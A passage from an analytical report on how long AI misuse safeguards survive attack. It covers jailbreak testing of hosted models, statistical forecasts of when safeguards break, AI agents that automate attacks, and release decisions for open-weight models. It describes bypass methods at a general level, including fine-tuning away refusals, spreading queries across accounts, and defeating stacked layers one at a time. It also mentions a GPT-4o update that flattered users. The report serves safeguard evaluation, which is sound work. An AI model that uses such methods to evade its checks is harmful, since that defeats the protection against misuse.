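The automatic grader may also have missed some successes. It missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human judges identified, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of biology successes at random, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed. The misses cannot have been entirely random, because expert-chosen attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, did pass the biology test. Even so, the results may somewhat overstate safety in biology. Grader error is less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT,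 because human reviewers found no true jailbreaks in 200 replies from earlier versions of those models.

### Results for the newest models

Public results for models released since then are less detailed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. In its November 2026 reports, that chance was 1.4% on chemical weapons for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% on chemical and 6.2% on biological weapons for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on chemical weapons after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures do not contradict FAR.AI's zeros for an earlier GPT model.

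On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another public index, which includes a test of whether models still refuse when attacked with common jailbreak techniques. Outside testing of hosted models is becoming routine, but a test built on common techniques mostly measures resistance to unskilled attackers.

### Why some hosted safeguards last longer

The best safeguards have held up partly because they cover few subjects. On one model, AISI needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. The company, the secrecy and the price per query were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Similarly, expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better overall in the other four domains.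 AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to safeguard, because a company can block more requests without annoying its customers. These results are encouraging for preventing biological misuse, but they are little guide to how well safeguards work against fraud or hacking.

Hiding internals from attackers probably slows them down, but it cannot explain why some hosted models resist so much better than others. An attacker who cannot see a classifier's score or a probe's activations has to work from blocked and unblocked replies, which rules out the direct searches that broke many image defenses. But Grok and Gemini hide their internals too, and random combinations of known tricks were enough to break them. The people who broke circuit breakers by hand also had only a chat window.

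The price of queries offers similarly limited protection, since an organized group could afford even $14,200. The risk of being noticed may be a greater obstacle. Testers made 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness in Anthropic's latest design, and thousands of blocked requests about nerve agents should stand out in a company's logs, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts. None of the tests described here measured how much protection account bans add, so their value remains a reasonable guess.

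Claude Fable 5 is a clear recent example of patching. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and that Anthropic restored access on July 1 after addressing it. According to the security company F5, Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow, not universal. Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of tests, though it also flags some legitimate coding requests. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, so its clean result in the cyber domain describes the repaired version.

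Patching also changes what "held up" means for these safeguards. Testers found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's 2025 challenge and for three of the four designs in its 2026 paper. The safeguards have lasted as part of a service that its owner keeps repairing. Most image defenses, by contrast, stayed as published while others worked out how to break them.

That repair work costs money, and both AISI and FAR.AI credit sustained investment for the progress. AISI checked whether more capable models were harder to jailbreak, and found that scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Timm and colleagues point out that the two models they could not break came from companies with more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The comparison covers only four companies, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits AISI's results. Investment pays for the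 narrow classifiers, the testing and the patches, so it is not a separate cause. Davies thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" and expects attackers to keep improving as well.

The developer of an open-weight model can't hide its internals, charge for queries, ban attackers or patch copies already downloaded. The developer can still invest heavily in safeguards before release and focus on a narrow subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. In AISI's tests, experts needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended hosted one.

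## Estimating how long an unbroken safeguard will last

Someone who plans to rely on a safeguard for the next year needs a forecast as well as a test result. Forecasters commonly gather similar safeguards, count how many failed and how soon, and assume the new one will do about as well. Insurers do this when they price a new driver's policy from the accident records of other drivers the same age.

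### One safeguard, several records

Statisticians call a group of similar cases a reference class, and every safeguard belongs to many of them. Consider a new classifier that screens a hosted model's traffic for help with biological weapons. It is a detector that runs alongside a model, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed all four of the detectors they attacked. It also resembles Anthropic's layered designs, and testers found universal jailbreaks for three of the four in the company's 2026 paper. But it covers biology, where FAR.AI's random search in July 2026 found no universal jailbreak on any of four models. The recorded failure rate is therefore four out of four, three out of four, or zero out of four, depending on the reference class.

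Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it affects every informative account of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He answers that a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the probability that this safeguard breaks" is incomplete until someone adds "given that it is a detector" or "given that it covers only biology". This removes the question of which figure is true, but Hájek concedes that people still have to decide which one to act on.

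A narrower class contains cases more like the new safeguard, but fewer of them. An evaluator can try several classes and see how much the estimate changes.

### How long five safeguards lasted

The table gives the time from first public version to first serious break for five well-known safeguards.

| Safeguard | Published | First serious break | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | January 2023 | March 2023, Krishna and colleagues | 2 |
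| RMU | March 2024 | June 2024, Hu and colleagues | 3 |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler | 1 |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024, Qi and colleagues | 4 |
| Filtered training data | August 2025 | October 2026, Rosati and colleagues, if it counts | 14 |

Several of these dates depend on what counts as a serious break. RMU's designers had acknowledged that fine-tuning would undo it, and Łucki and colleagues published more thorough attacks in September 2024, six months after RMU's release. Schwinn and Geisler's attack on circuit breakers needed access that users of a hosted model do not have. The claim that circuit breakers resist single-turn text attacks stood until October 2025, 16 months after it was published.

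The last row is the most doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues consider filtering tamper-resistant if the attacked model's score on WMDP biology stays below the baseline. The October 2026 challenge used a much shorter attack and did not clearly close the gap on held-out questions, so it weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. Other researchers still treat filtering as the best option available. Maiwald and colleagues called it the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, even though they reversed it with few resources in protein models, and in November Glarou and Jaggi described it as "substantially more durable" than unlearning after training. The calculations below therefore count filtering as broken in one case and unbroken in the other.

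### Three forecasts

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, counts outcomes and ignores time. If s out of n cases ended in a break, then

P(the next one breaks) = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

For the twelve safeguards that Nasr and colleagues bypassed, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 13/14, or 93%, chance that the next one will be broken too. The estimate never reaches 100% because the rule starts by assuming that every break rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. For the nine image defenses of 2018, of which Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven at least partly, the rule gives 8/11, or 73%.

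The five survival times support a forecast in months if safeguards break at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay. The best estimate of that rate is the number of breaks divided by the total months survived, so

P(surviving t months) = exp( −(breaks / total months) × t ).

Five breaks in 24 months is a rate of 2.5 a year, which gives a safeguard an exp(−2.5), or about 8%, chance of surviving a year. If filtering was still unbroken after its 14 months, the count is four breaks in the same 24 months, and the chance is 14%.

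The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published another rule in 1993, which uses only the age of the thing in question:

P(lasting at least this much longer) = past / (past + future).

A safeguard that has lasted 14 months then has a 14/26 chance, or 54%, of lasting 12 more.

An evaluator should distrust the precision of these figures, whichever rule they choose. With only five breaks, a 95% confidence interval for the constant-rate forecast runs from under 1% to 44%. Using the later break dates for RMU and circuit breakers raises the total to 42 months and the forecast from 8% to 24%, or to 32% if filtering is unbroken.

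### Why the forecasts disagree

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next safeguard will be broken if someone chooses and attacks it in the same way as the earlier ones. It doesn't estimate when the safeguard will be broken, or whether anyone will ever attack it that way.

The other two rules both forecast how long a safeguard will last, but they treat its age differently. With a constant break rate, a safeguard that has lasted 14 months has the same 8% chance of lasting another year as a new one. Under Gott's rule, the break rate falls as the safeguard gets older, so its chance of lasting another year rises from 8% at one month old to 29% at five months and 54% at 14 months.

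An older safeguard may be more likely to keep lasting, because weak safeguards tend to break early. Suppose that half of all safeguards are weak, with a 50% chance of breaking each month, and half are strong, with a 2% chance. A new safeguard of unknown type has a 39% chance of lasting a year. After 14 months, almost all the weak ones will have broken, so a survivor is very probably strong and has a 78% chance of lasting another year, even though no safeguard has become stronger.

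Gott justified the rule differently, by arguing that an observer is unlikely to come across something at a special moment in its life. The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that this argument establishes less than it seems to. Among things in progress at a random moment, half are in the first half of their lives, so the rule is right on average for something whose age nobody has checked. Once the age is known, the forecast should be

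P(lasting at least this much longer) = S(past + future) / S(past),

where S(t) is the share of such things that last at least t. This matches Gott's rule only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which describes something with no typical lifespan. The constant-rate forecast uses the same formula with a different S(t). Choosing between the two rules therefore means deciding how long such things usually last, which brings back the choice of reference class.

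The rule passed a test in *Space Longevity*, where Gott applied it to the 313 world leaders in power on May 27, 1993. The rule gave a 95% chance that each leader's remaining time in office would be between 1/39 and 39 times the time already served. The prediction was right for 94.55% of them, with one case undecided.

Caves accepts that Gott's rule works for a sample chosen without regard to age, but objects to its use on individual cases. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in a university department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six oldest dogs, all over ten, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

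Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Safeguards have several, such as the few months a research team may need to design, run and publish an attack, and the year or two within which companies often replace a model. The 54% is therefore poorly supported as a forecast for a particular safeguard. Caves adds that watching how something develops is usually more informative than any general assumption about its lifespan. For a safeguard, that means finding out who is attacking it and how close they have come to breaking it.

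### Who attacks what, and what they publish

All three forecasts assume that the known cases are a fair sample. They aren't, for several reasons that push in different directions.

The five safeguards in the table are well known partly because people broke them. Adding five others that had each gone a year without a break would raise the constant-rate forecast from 8% to 49%. Attackers also tend to choose targets they expect to break, since a failed attack is hard to publish. Even Nasr and colleagues left out a design that would probably have survived. Nobody knows how many failed attacks go unreported, but counting eight of them alongside the twelve breaks would lower Laplace's figure from 93% to 59% (13/22).

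Safeguards that nobody attacks cause the opposite error. They stay unbroken indefinitely, so a forecast that counts months without attacks as survival will be too optimistic. This also undermines the argument for trusting older safeguards, because weak ones get broken over time only if someone is testing them. The five extra safeguards in the example above would be worth counting only if attackers had seriously tried to break them.

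The cases are also not fully independent. Circuit breakers grew out of RMU, and TAR starts with an unlearning method similar to RMU, so three of the five rows use related methods. Nicholas Carlini helped write the studies that broke the image defenses in 2018 and 2020 and the twelve language-model safeguards in 2025. Those twelve fall into four kinds, and Nasr and colleagues used the same few attack methods on all of them. If they amount to only four independent cases, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6, or 83%, chance that the next safeguard will be broken. One skilled group with a general method can break many safeguards in a row. Such a run is strong evidence about safeguards of the same kinds but weaker evidence about new kinds.

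### Counting effort instead of months

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed a better measure of security than calendar time: the effort an attacker spends before a breach, including money, time, skill and experience. The paper compared breaches with ordinary equipment failures. Reliability engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails, but they try to count only the time when it is under load. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, they may count the times it has to act, because quiet years reveal little about whether it works. Similarly, years without a breach reveal little about a computer system's security if nobody has attacked it.

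This splits the forecast into two parts. One is how likely a break is for a given amount of effort, which depends mostly on the safeguard. The other is how much effort attackers will spend each month, which depends on who is interested in it. In the simplest case,

P(surviving t months) = exp( −(breaks per hour of effort) × (hours per month) × t ).

Suppose two equally strong safeguards each break on average once per 500 hours of skilled effort. Attackers spend 10 hours a month on the first and 100 on the second. After a year, the first has a 79% chance of being unbroken and the second a 9% chance. Someone who compared only how long each had lasted would think the first was much stronger.

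The time a safeguard has been public can differ greatly from the effort spent attacking it. Anthropic's week-long public challenge in 2025 drew about 3,700 hours of attacks, which was probably a harder test than many published safeguards face in years. AISI also measured effort when it compared two models, and found that the time an expert needed to break the safeguards rose about 40-fold from one to the other.

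Effort is hard to measure, though. An hour of a specialist's work may achieve more than a hundred hours of a volunteer's, and Littlewood and colleagues note that attackers can learn offline or practice on a different system, where nobody records their time. The number of fine-tuning steps is not a fully objective measure either, since Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling a model's weights changes how many steps an attack takes. Even with a good measure of past effort, a developer does not know how much effort attackers will make next year.

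Littlewood and colleagues also advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because these are breached often enough for researchers to estimate a rate. Attempts to measure extremely high reliability in software had been notably unsuccessful. Estimates matter most for safeguards that must fail extremely rarely, such as those against biological weapons, but researchers will also have the least data on them.

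### What a run of failed attacks can establish

When testers record no successes at all, statisticians often use the rule of three, which also lies behind FAR.AI's minimum cost for breaking the strongest models. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate, which for large n is

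p ≈ 3/n.

The same calculation works for hours if breaks arrive at a constant rate. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's latest classifier design without finding a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the rate is 3/1,736, or about one break every 580 hours. The test was large by the standards of the field, but it can't rule out breaks at that rate, which would mean about one every week and a half for ten people working full time.

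The rule also requires future attempts to resemble past ones. This is reasonable for parachutes from the same factory, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. Early searches for text that jailbreaks RMU failed, and the rule would have given a smaller limit after each failure. Łucki and colleagues then adapted the search, and it succeeded.

Attempts by the same person are not independent either. If 100 testers each try 1,000 small variations of one idea, they make 100,000 attempts, and the rule gives a limit of 0.003%. But they have tried only about 100 ideas, for which the limit is 3%. An attacker who finds a method that works can also reuse or publish it, after which the success rate may be close to 100%.

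### Cryptography as the comparison

Cryptography has a longer record of people publishing designs and inviting others to break them. In 2017 the US standards institute NIST published 69 proposals for encryption and signature methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Bernstein (2023) tracked them in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*. He counted a proposal as broken if its smallest recommended version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a widely used cipher.

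Bernstein (2023) reports that researchers had broken 48% of the 69 proposals by late 2023. They had broken 25% of those that were still unbroken when the first round ended, and 36% of those that NIST chose for the second round. Experts had studied the proposals for over a year before choosing, but their selection did worse than keeping every unbroken proposal would have.

Bernstein points out a bias that applies equally to safeguards. Any process that skips publicly broken designs has a perfect record on the day it makes its selection, even if some of the chosen designs are breakable. The record becomes informative only after attackers have had more time. SIKE, one of the 69, is an extreme case. NIST advanced it to the fourth round in July 2022, a few weeks before researchers broke it. SIKE had then been public for about four and a half years, so Gott's rule would have given it an 82% chance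 of lasting another year.

The comparison is useful because cryptographers have a fixed list of candidates, an agreed definition of a break, and many skilled people competing to find one, all of which safeguard testers lack. Because the list is known in advance, the unbroken designs stay in the count. The results also show that new designs do not always break quickly. Bernstein cites an estimate, based on 15 candidates for the AES standard, that a new cipher has about a one-in-three chance of a public break within 12 months. That leaves about a two-in-three chance of surviving a year, compared with the 8% estimated from the five safeguards.

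Language-model safeguards have a harder task than ciphers. A cipher has to make a message unreadable to everyone without the key, while a safeguard has to help a chemistry student and refuse a poisoner who may ask nearly the same question. Cryptographers can often add a safety margin by using a longer key, but nobody has found an equivalent setting for safeguards. A cryptographic break may also be only theoretical, because an attack can need less computation than the cipher was designed to require and still need far too much to carry out, whereas most safeguard breaks are attacks that work in practice.

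These differences suggest that cryptography's survival rates are too optimistic for safeguards. Bernstein also warns that cryptography's true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones, since there may be attacks that nobody has found or published.

Bernstein describes a model of cryptography in which every system is breakable, and the chance that someone has found the break rises toward 100% with the time spent looking, at a different speed for each system. A broken system then seems to confirm the model, but an unbroken one doesn't count against it, because it can always be said to need more time. The claim that all safeguards eventually fail has the same weakness unless whoever makes it also states how much effort the break should take.

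### Whether AI attackers shorten survival times

A forecast based on past breaks also assumes that future attackers will work at about the same speed, but AI agents may make them faster. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a fixed computing budget, then let them propose, test and revise new methods on their own. One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best new method got past it on 80% of 40 harmful requests held back for testing, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' best method succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

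The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing attacks, and rarely produced new ideas. Recombining and tuning may be enough for many targets, since Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to circumvent thirteen image defenses. But the agents did much worse without the library, and all their attacks required white-box access. In an earlier benchmark cited in *Claudini*, the best agents broke 75% of image defenses written as exercises but only 21% of those from real research. However, AISI's automated method, announced in February 2026, works against well-defended hosted systems.

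None of these results measures how long a safeguard lasts. The table gives no evidence of a trend, because the newest safeguard, which lasted longest, is a single case and differs in kind from the others. The agents' effect on how long safeguards last will also depend on who uses them. *Claudini* argues that designers should treat this kind of automated attack as the minimum test for a new safeguard. If designers run it before publication, they will never publish many of the weak safeguards, and the ones they do publish should last longer.

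If only attackers use the agents, they will break safeguards sooner, even if the safeguards are as strong as before. If agents multiplied the skilled effort aimed at a safeguard by ten, attackers would do in six weeks what used to take 14 months.

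## Deciding how much may rest on an unbroken safeguard

Someone deciding whether to release a model has to consider how likely its safeguard is to break, how much harm a break would do, and whether anyone could repair it. People who agree on the likelihood can still disagree about how much to rely on the safeguard.

### Four views on when to trust a safeguard

The strictest view treats a safeguard as unproven until strong attackers have adapted their methods to it and still failed to break it. The best argument for this view is that the designers of TAR, circuit breakers and most of the image defenses tested their own work and missed attacks that outsiders soon found. But the view doesn't include a standard for how many failed attacks are enough. It also leaves out the value of a safeguard that experts can break but most other people can't.

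Another approach is to judge a safeguard by how much time and effort realistic attackers would need to get past it. A lone amateur may give up after a month of blocked requests, even if a professional would get through in a day. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method based on this idea. This approach works less well when attackers share what they find.

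Others would rely only on a proof or a clear mechanism, since either could cover attacks nobody has thought of. Proofs are not yet practical for this purpose. Current ones don't scale to large models and assume that a model will be used under the conditions in which it was tested, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by experts from more than 30 countries.

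In November 2026, the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI published release guidelines titled *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In them, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue for filtering training data on the grounds that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

But a filter may be too weak for this mechanism to work. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Circuit breakers also had a plausible mechanism and were still broken, so a plausible mechanism is a good reason to test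 a safeguard but can't replace the test.

The remaining view is that nobody should depend on a single safeguard. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) compare layered safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. They add that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can defeat several.

### How much a second layer adds

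Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss between 1%, if their failures are independent, and 10%, if they fail on the same attacks. For cases in between, let p be each layer's failure rate and ρ the correlation between their failures. Then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and a modest correlation of 0.3, both layers miss 3.7% of attacks, nearly four times the figure for independent layers.

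Adding layers does not remove a weakness that they all share. Suppose each layer misses 10% of all attacks, and 2% of all attacks get past every layer, perhaps because they use a language that none of the classifiers was trained on. If the layers' other failures are independent, two layers together miss 2.7% of attacks, three miss 2.1%, and ten miss 2.0%. The developer would do better to fix the shared weakness than to add a fourth layer.

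These figures also assume that the attacker doesn't learn from failure. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker needs 69 independent attempts for an even chance of success, compared with seven against a single layer. But if the replies reveal which layer blocked each attempt, the attacker can work on one layer at a time. Each layer would take about ten attempts on average, so beating both would take about 20 instead of 100, provided that the two tricks work together. The attacker can then reuse the combination to get past both layers every time.

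An evaluator should ask for results from attacks on the whole system and for evidence that its layers fail on different attacks. Anthropic provided some evidence of this kind when it found that its probe's errors correlated less with the large classifier's. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should count only the layers inside the weights.

### Failures that can be repaired and failures that cannot

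*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the platform Hugging Face. Such platforms can remove a model, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, according to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. A determined attacker can still find a copy elsewhere.

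Suppose attackers find a serious break once a year on average, and a company needs a month to notice and repair it. Its hosted model is then exposed for one month in every 13, or about 8% of the time. If the company publishes the weights instead, it cannot repair the safeguard after a break. If the rate of breaks is constant, that safeguard has a 37% chance of surviving the first year and a 5% chance of surviving three.

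The hosted figure is optimistic if attackers keep their methods secret, since the company can't repair a break it hasn't noticed. Even so, test results that justify hosting a model can be far too weak to justify publishing its weights. A safeguard in published weights has to withstand every attack anyone invents while the model is still worth misusing, and tests before release can't include attacks that don't exist yet.

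Developers can delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* commits the company to staged releases, and Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. A company can fix whatever problems people find in the early stages, but not after it publishes the weights.

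### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. An inability case is an argument that the model could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards, while a control case is an argument that the safeguards will prevent harm the model could otherwise cause.

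The example by Clymer and colleagues is a control case for a hosted model. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban, and the developer adds that time. Let E(r) be the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers, and Q the number of requests a day that an attacker would make if there were no safeguards. If p(t) is the chance that an attacker has succeeded after t days, then

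p with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, at time r/Q.

Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and would ask for ten a day, which takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer then estimates

yearly harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success,

where the average covers how long different attackers are willing to persist. Subtracting the harm expected without the AI model gives the harm that the model adds. If hardly anyone would persist for 90 days, a safeguard that experts can break may still prevent most of the harm.

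This model turns a figure such as "seven hours to a jailbreak" into something a company can act on, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters". It covers only novice attackers with less than $30,000, and it suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests. They consider this kind of case difficult to make when a few answers would be enough to cause harm.

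A published jailbreak could also suddenly reduce E(r) to almost zero. The developer in the example therefore has testers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on black markets, and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation with example settings, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a fix within a month would be fast enough. A developer who has published the weights can keep searching but can't fix the weaknesses found, so this kind of argument doesn't work for an open release.

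The example follows *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, official guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Under this guidance, developers should state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they assume, list the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular retesting, and decide whether all this is sufficient. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess it. Each developer decides what counts as sufficient, so two companies could follow every step and reach opposite decisions on similar evidence.

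Few companies publish enough for outsiders to check such a decision. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites an OECD study of 20 organizations, which found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched actual practice.

### What developers publish before releasing weights

For open releases, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step", and the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues also calls for extra testing because attackers can remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

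Such results are rare. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only that for gpt-oss reported tests of what the model could do after tampering. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that Meta reported evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without giving its methods or results, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model.

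To test gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like it from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% while preserving its abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser. The retrained model scored below o3, an earlier hosted OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio.

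OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

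OpenAI in effect broke its own safeguard and asked whether the resulting model was acceptable. This is an inability case, so the argument doesn't depend on how long the refusals last. The argument can still fail if someone later finds better training methods or tools than OpenAI used.

Both Tse and colleagues and the 2026 report point out that the comparison with other open models also has a weakness, which is that small increases in risk compound. If every release raises the risk by 10% over the one before, each looks acceptable, but ten of them multiply the risk by 2.6.

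### An invented release, from claim to verdict

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of Heron, a hypothetical model that it has trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. The company claims that an attacker with $1 million of computing power could not make Heron useful to a novice trying to produce a known biological weapon. Before any testing, outside experts choose a test of practical laboratory problem-solving and set a limit of 60 points. They would expect a model that scores higher to give a novice substantial help.

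Two outside teams who know how the safeguard works attack it for 600 hours and do not break it. The company also wants to know what attackers could do with Heron if someone did break it. It takes a copy of Heron saved before it added the safeguard, trains away the refusals, trains the copy further on biology and gives it web search.

| Version tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Heron after the outside teams' best attack | 31 |
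| Heron without the safeguard, trained further on biology | 72 |
| Best existing open-weight model, altered in the same way | 55 |

The failure of strong adaptive attackers does not seem enough on its own to justify the release. By the rule of three, 600 hours without a break can't rule out an average of one every 200 hours. If skilled attackers spend 50 hours a month on Heron, they might break it in about four months. The effort required offers little protection, because one group could publish an altered copy for everyone else. Users can also switch off any filter outside the weights, which leaves only the safeguard itself, and the company has no proof that it works.

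The company should not publish the weights. Without the safeguard, Heron scores 12 points above the limit and 17 points above any model attackers can already download, so publishing would depend entirely on a safeguard that nobody could repair. The company could instead host Heron with classifiers, monitoring and a control case of its own. The 600 hours would count for more then, because the company could respond to a break.

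The verdict would change if the copy without the safeguard scored clearly below 60, with enough margin to allow for better tools and training methods. If that copy had scored 40, the company could publish Heron even if the outside teams had broken the safeguard on their first day. Another 600 hours of failed attacks would not change the verdict, because they would only extend the four months to eight.
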